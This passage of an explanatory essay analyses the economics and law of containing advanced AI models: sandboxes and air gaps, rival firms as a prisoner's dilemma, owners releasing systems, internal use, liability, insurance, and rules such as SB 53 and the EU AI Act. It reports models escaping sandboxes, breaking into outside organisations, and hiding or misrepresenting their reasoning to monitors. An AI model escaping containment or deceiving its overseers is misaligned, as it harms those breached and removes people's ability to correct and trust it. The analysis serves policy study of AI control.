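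Firms don't collect all the benefits either, because customers often get more from a product than they pay for it. If the firm collects only half of V, the sandbox costs it $5 million in lost value instead of $10 million, and it keeps the sandbox even though it would pay only a tenth of the damage. Uncollected benefits can also make a firm too cautious. The system with r at 0.4 is worth $60 million a year more when connected, and the sandbox saves $27 million, so society would be better off connecting it. But a firm that paid for all the damage and collected 40 per cent of the value would keep the sandbox, because it would lose $24 million in value and save $27 million.

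### What rivals add to the cost

Steven Adler doubted that an air gap was worth its overhead for a company that adopted one alone. Besides bearing the overhead, such a company would fall behind its rivals, by about five weeks a year if its researchers worked 10 per cent more slowly. If every company adopted an air gap, each would still bear the overhead, but none would fall behind the others.

The table extends the worked case to two identical rival firms. Each would pay half the damage from its own breaches, and a connected firm takes $15 million of business a year from a sandboxed one. The figures are the first firm's yearly total, in millions of dollars.

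| | Rival sandboxes | Rival connects |
|---|---|---|
| Firm sandboxes | 69.5 | 54.5 |
| Firm connects | 77 | 62 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns $7.5 million more by connecting. The rival faces the same figures, so both connect and earn $62 million each, instead of the $69.5 million each they would earn by staying sandboxed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The $15 million isn't a loss to society because it only moves from one firm to the other. Society is still $34 million a year worse off when both connect.

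The decisions of October 2026 are some evidence that rivalry is not always this strong. InfoCom points out that Anthropic began restricting its models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own change. No law required either company to act. But both restricted access during training or internal tests and left their customers' products connected, so neither gave its customers much reason to leave. Both had also recently had to explain a series of break-ins.

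Investors add to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the two companies trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Both were preparing to go public, and Anthropic has since done so.

### Owners who open the sandbox themselves

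Most research on containment examines whether a system could escape. Kaj Sotala, who studies the risks of advanced AI, has argued that this overlooks the simpler possibility that the owner releases it. An owner might do so to make a profit, respond to pressure from competitors or commit crimes, or because they believe the system deserves freedom, wrongly trust that it is safe, or are desperate. Even a perfect sandbox can't prevent such a release, because the owner controls access to the system.

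The argument matters most when a breach could do enormous damage. If a breach would cost $50 billion, the system in the worked case is worth $20 million a year in its sandbox but loses an average of $928 million a year once connected. A 2.1 per cent chance each year that the owner connects it is enough to cancel its whole value. The chance of a technical breach of the sandbox in the worked case is 0.1 per cent, so anyone judging the system from outside should worry more about the owner's intentions than about the sandbox. If ten owners each have a 2 per cent chance of opening the sandbox of such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent.

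Some researchers reply that people who work seriously on oracles never expected several organisations to keep such systems safely for years. They hoped that one careful project could use an oracle for a few months to make the world safer before others caught up. This plan shortens the time owners have to resist the temptation to connect the system, but it requires a single project with a clear lead, and in 2026 several companies have models of similar ability. Everyone else would also have to trust the leading project.

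Owners also have options between keeping a system closed and releasing it to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI sell their most capable models for cybersecurity to selected defenders. Selective access brings in some of the income that would otherwise tempt a company towards a full release. But it mainly limits misuse, and a vetted customer may still connect the model to the internet.

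### Keeping a model inside the company

The staff debate of November 2026 was about a different compromise, in which the company never releases its strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests the models have been hard and sometimes impossible to control, and the most advanced have hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written misleading accounts of it. Some staff think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

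Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the article how widespread the fears are.

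Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is right, because companies keep such models to use them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release but that its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing data. A model that writes a company's code needs access to that company's computers, and it may have weaker safeguards than a product. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with leading researchers at both companies, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

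Internal use also separates the people who benefit from those at risk. If a company sells access to a sandboxed model, the public bears some of the danger but gets useful answers in return. If it keeps a connected model to itself, the public bears the danger of a breach and gets only what the company later chooses to share, such as a proof or a better product. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some insiders favour letting outsiders use the strongest models only through products for business, science and mathematics. If those products returned only answers, customers would be using an oracle, and the public would get much of its informational value.

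### Common rules and their reach

A rule that binds every competitor removes the penalty for caution. In the two-firm table, requiring both firms to sandbox would raise each one's total from $62 million to $69.5 million, so both have a reason to ask for such a rule. This may partly explain why AI companies and their staff have called for limits on themselves. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter asking for tools that could slow automated AI development (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026).

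Firms have less reason to support a rule when they pay for little of the damage. If the two firms paid for a tenth of the damage instead of half, each would earn $70 million with both connected and $69.9 million with both sandboxed. Neither would gain from the rule, so an official enforcing it could expect both to look for ways around it.

Safety rules also have limited reach. An American law might not apply to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that made one of the models that got past a sandbox in 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that users can simply remove its safeguards. *Lázadnak a mesterséges intelligencia adatközpontjai ellen*, in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, concludes that safety rules can last only if several companies, and preferably several great powers, accept similar terms.

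The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that without an international consensus, the United States should not ban models with advanced hacking skills, because defenders would turn to Chinese models instead. His argument works against a ban on using such models but is much weaker against isolating them. A defender can use a model with no internet connection to search a copy of its own software for flaws, and testing behind an air gap does not make the finished product worse.

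A partial rule can still help a great deal. Suppose five identical firms each face expected breach damage of $20 million a year if their AI system is connected and $1 million if it is sandboxed. A rule that makes four of them sandbox their systems cuts the total from $100 million to $24 million. The rule increases total damage only if the fifth firm's expected damage rises above $96 million, nearly five times its original level. That could happen if the fifth firm took over most of the others' business and handled it carelessly.

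### The open letter of October 2026

In October scientists including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton published an open letter about models capable of cyberattacks. Reports count more than 200, 463 and 499 signatures, presumably because people kept signing. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models should adopt high-assurance containment at once and "initially default to air gapping". An international body should set standards for methods that allow more access than an air gap and keep a record of containment failures. Organisations should have to report those failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

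The signatories want the air gap only until better standards exist, but even a temporary one is expensive. In the earlier comparison of five degrees of access, an air gap was worth $8.5 million less per year than an offline copy of the web. The air gap becomes the better choice only if a breach would cost more than $18 billion. Someone who thinks a breach could cripple a power grid might believe it would cost that much. An air gap is also a practical default because an inspector can check whether a cable is missing more easily than whether a complicated sandbox has a flaw.

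According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, the signatories blamed people as well as models for the incidents. They called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" and argued that stronger sandboxes and procedures could have prevented them.

The reporting duty would address another gap between a company's interests and society's. A company that discloses a failure bears all the embarrassment, while every other operator gets a better estimate of p. Clean records are also more useful when operators share them. Ten operators with 1,000 clean runs each, on similar systems and sandboxes, could together rule out breach rates above 0.03 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for each alone, but only if they also reported their failures.

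### What the law makes a firm pay

A firm's share of D depends on whether anyone traces the breach to it, whether a court then holds it liable, and whether it can pay. If the chances of these are 50, 40 and 50 per cent (invented figures), the firm pays a tenth of the damage on average, as in the example. Tracing is far from certain, since two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into learned of the breach only when Anthropic told them.

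Criminal law offers limited help. *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), from the office of Representative Ted Lieu, points out that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony. But computer crime laws generally require intent to break in, which OpenAI's staff did not have. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and American courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial. Failure to take reasonable care should get easier to prove, because after the incidents of 2026 no developer can call a breach unforeseeable, and agreed containment standards would give judges a benchmark for its conduct.

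Even under perfect liability, a firm can lose no more than it owns. In the earlier distribution of breaches, the average cost was about $50 million, but one in 100 cost $4 billion. A firm with $100 million in assets would go bankrupt in that case and leave the other $3.9 billion unpaid, so its average loss is about $11 million, or 22 per cent of the average damage. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that a laboratory whose model did harm would face "incredible" liabilities, according to Tom's Hardware. That may deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a start-up has far less to lose.

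Insurance can restore the incentive if the premium depends on the firm's precautions. In the worked case, an insurer that covered all the damage and charged the expected cost would set the premium at $20 million a year for the connected system and $1 million for the sandboxed one. The firm would then pay $19 million more in premiums if it connected the system, so it would choose the sandbox. If the insurer couldn't distinguish the two and charged the same for both, connecting would save the firm $8 million in monitoring without raising its premium, so it would connect. Insurers also limit what they pay, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

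Few laws deal directly with internal use. The United States has no federal law specifically governing these models, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, and the Trump administration prefers a voluntary code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest. Large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. The law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, which matters for employees like those who spoke to Mills. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although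 they must also report some cases of a model deceiving them. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore go unreported. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Developers of general-purpose models can owe up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. However, the act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. The act exempts research and testing before that point, and its preamble suggests that a model used only for a company's internal processes is usually outside its scope. Lawyers disagree about how far these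 exclusions apply when a company uses an unreleased model to build the products it sells.

| Rule or promise | Legally binding? | Covers internal use? | Requires a sandbox? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, for catastrophic risks | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes, on similar terms | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Probably not if use is purely internal | No |
| White House accord | No | Yes, through internal controls | No |
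| Companies' own policies | Only where a law enforces them | Often | Sometimes |

The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026 has no formal means of enforcement. Companies' own policies have a mixed record. After the attack on Hugging Face, safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models might have crossed a threshold at which the company's own rules required it to pause their development. OpenAI did pause some training that summer and again in September, but it decided for itself whether and when its rules applied. California's law changes this a little, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can't be fined for breaking a commitment they never made, such as isolating their models.
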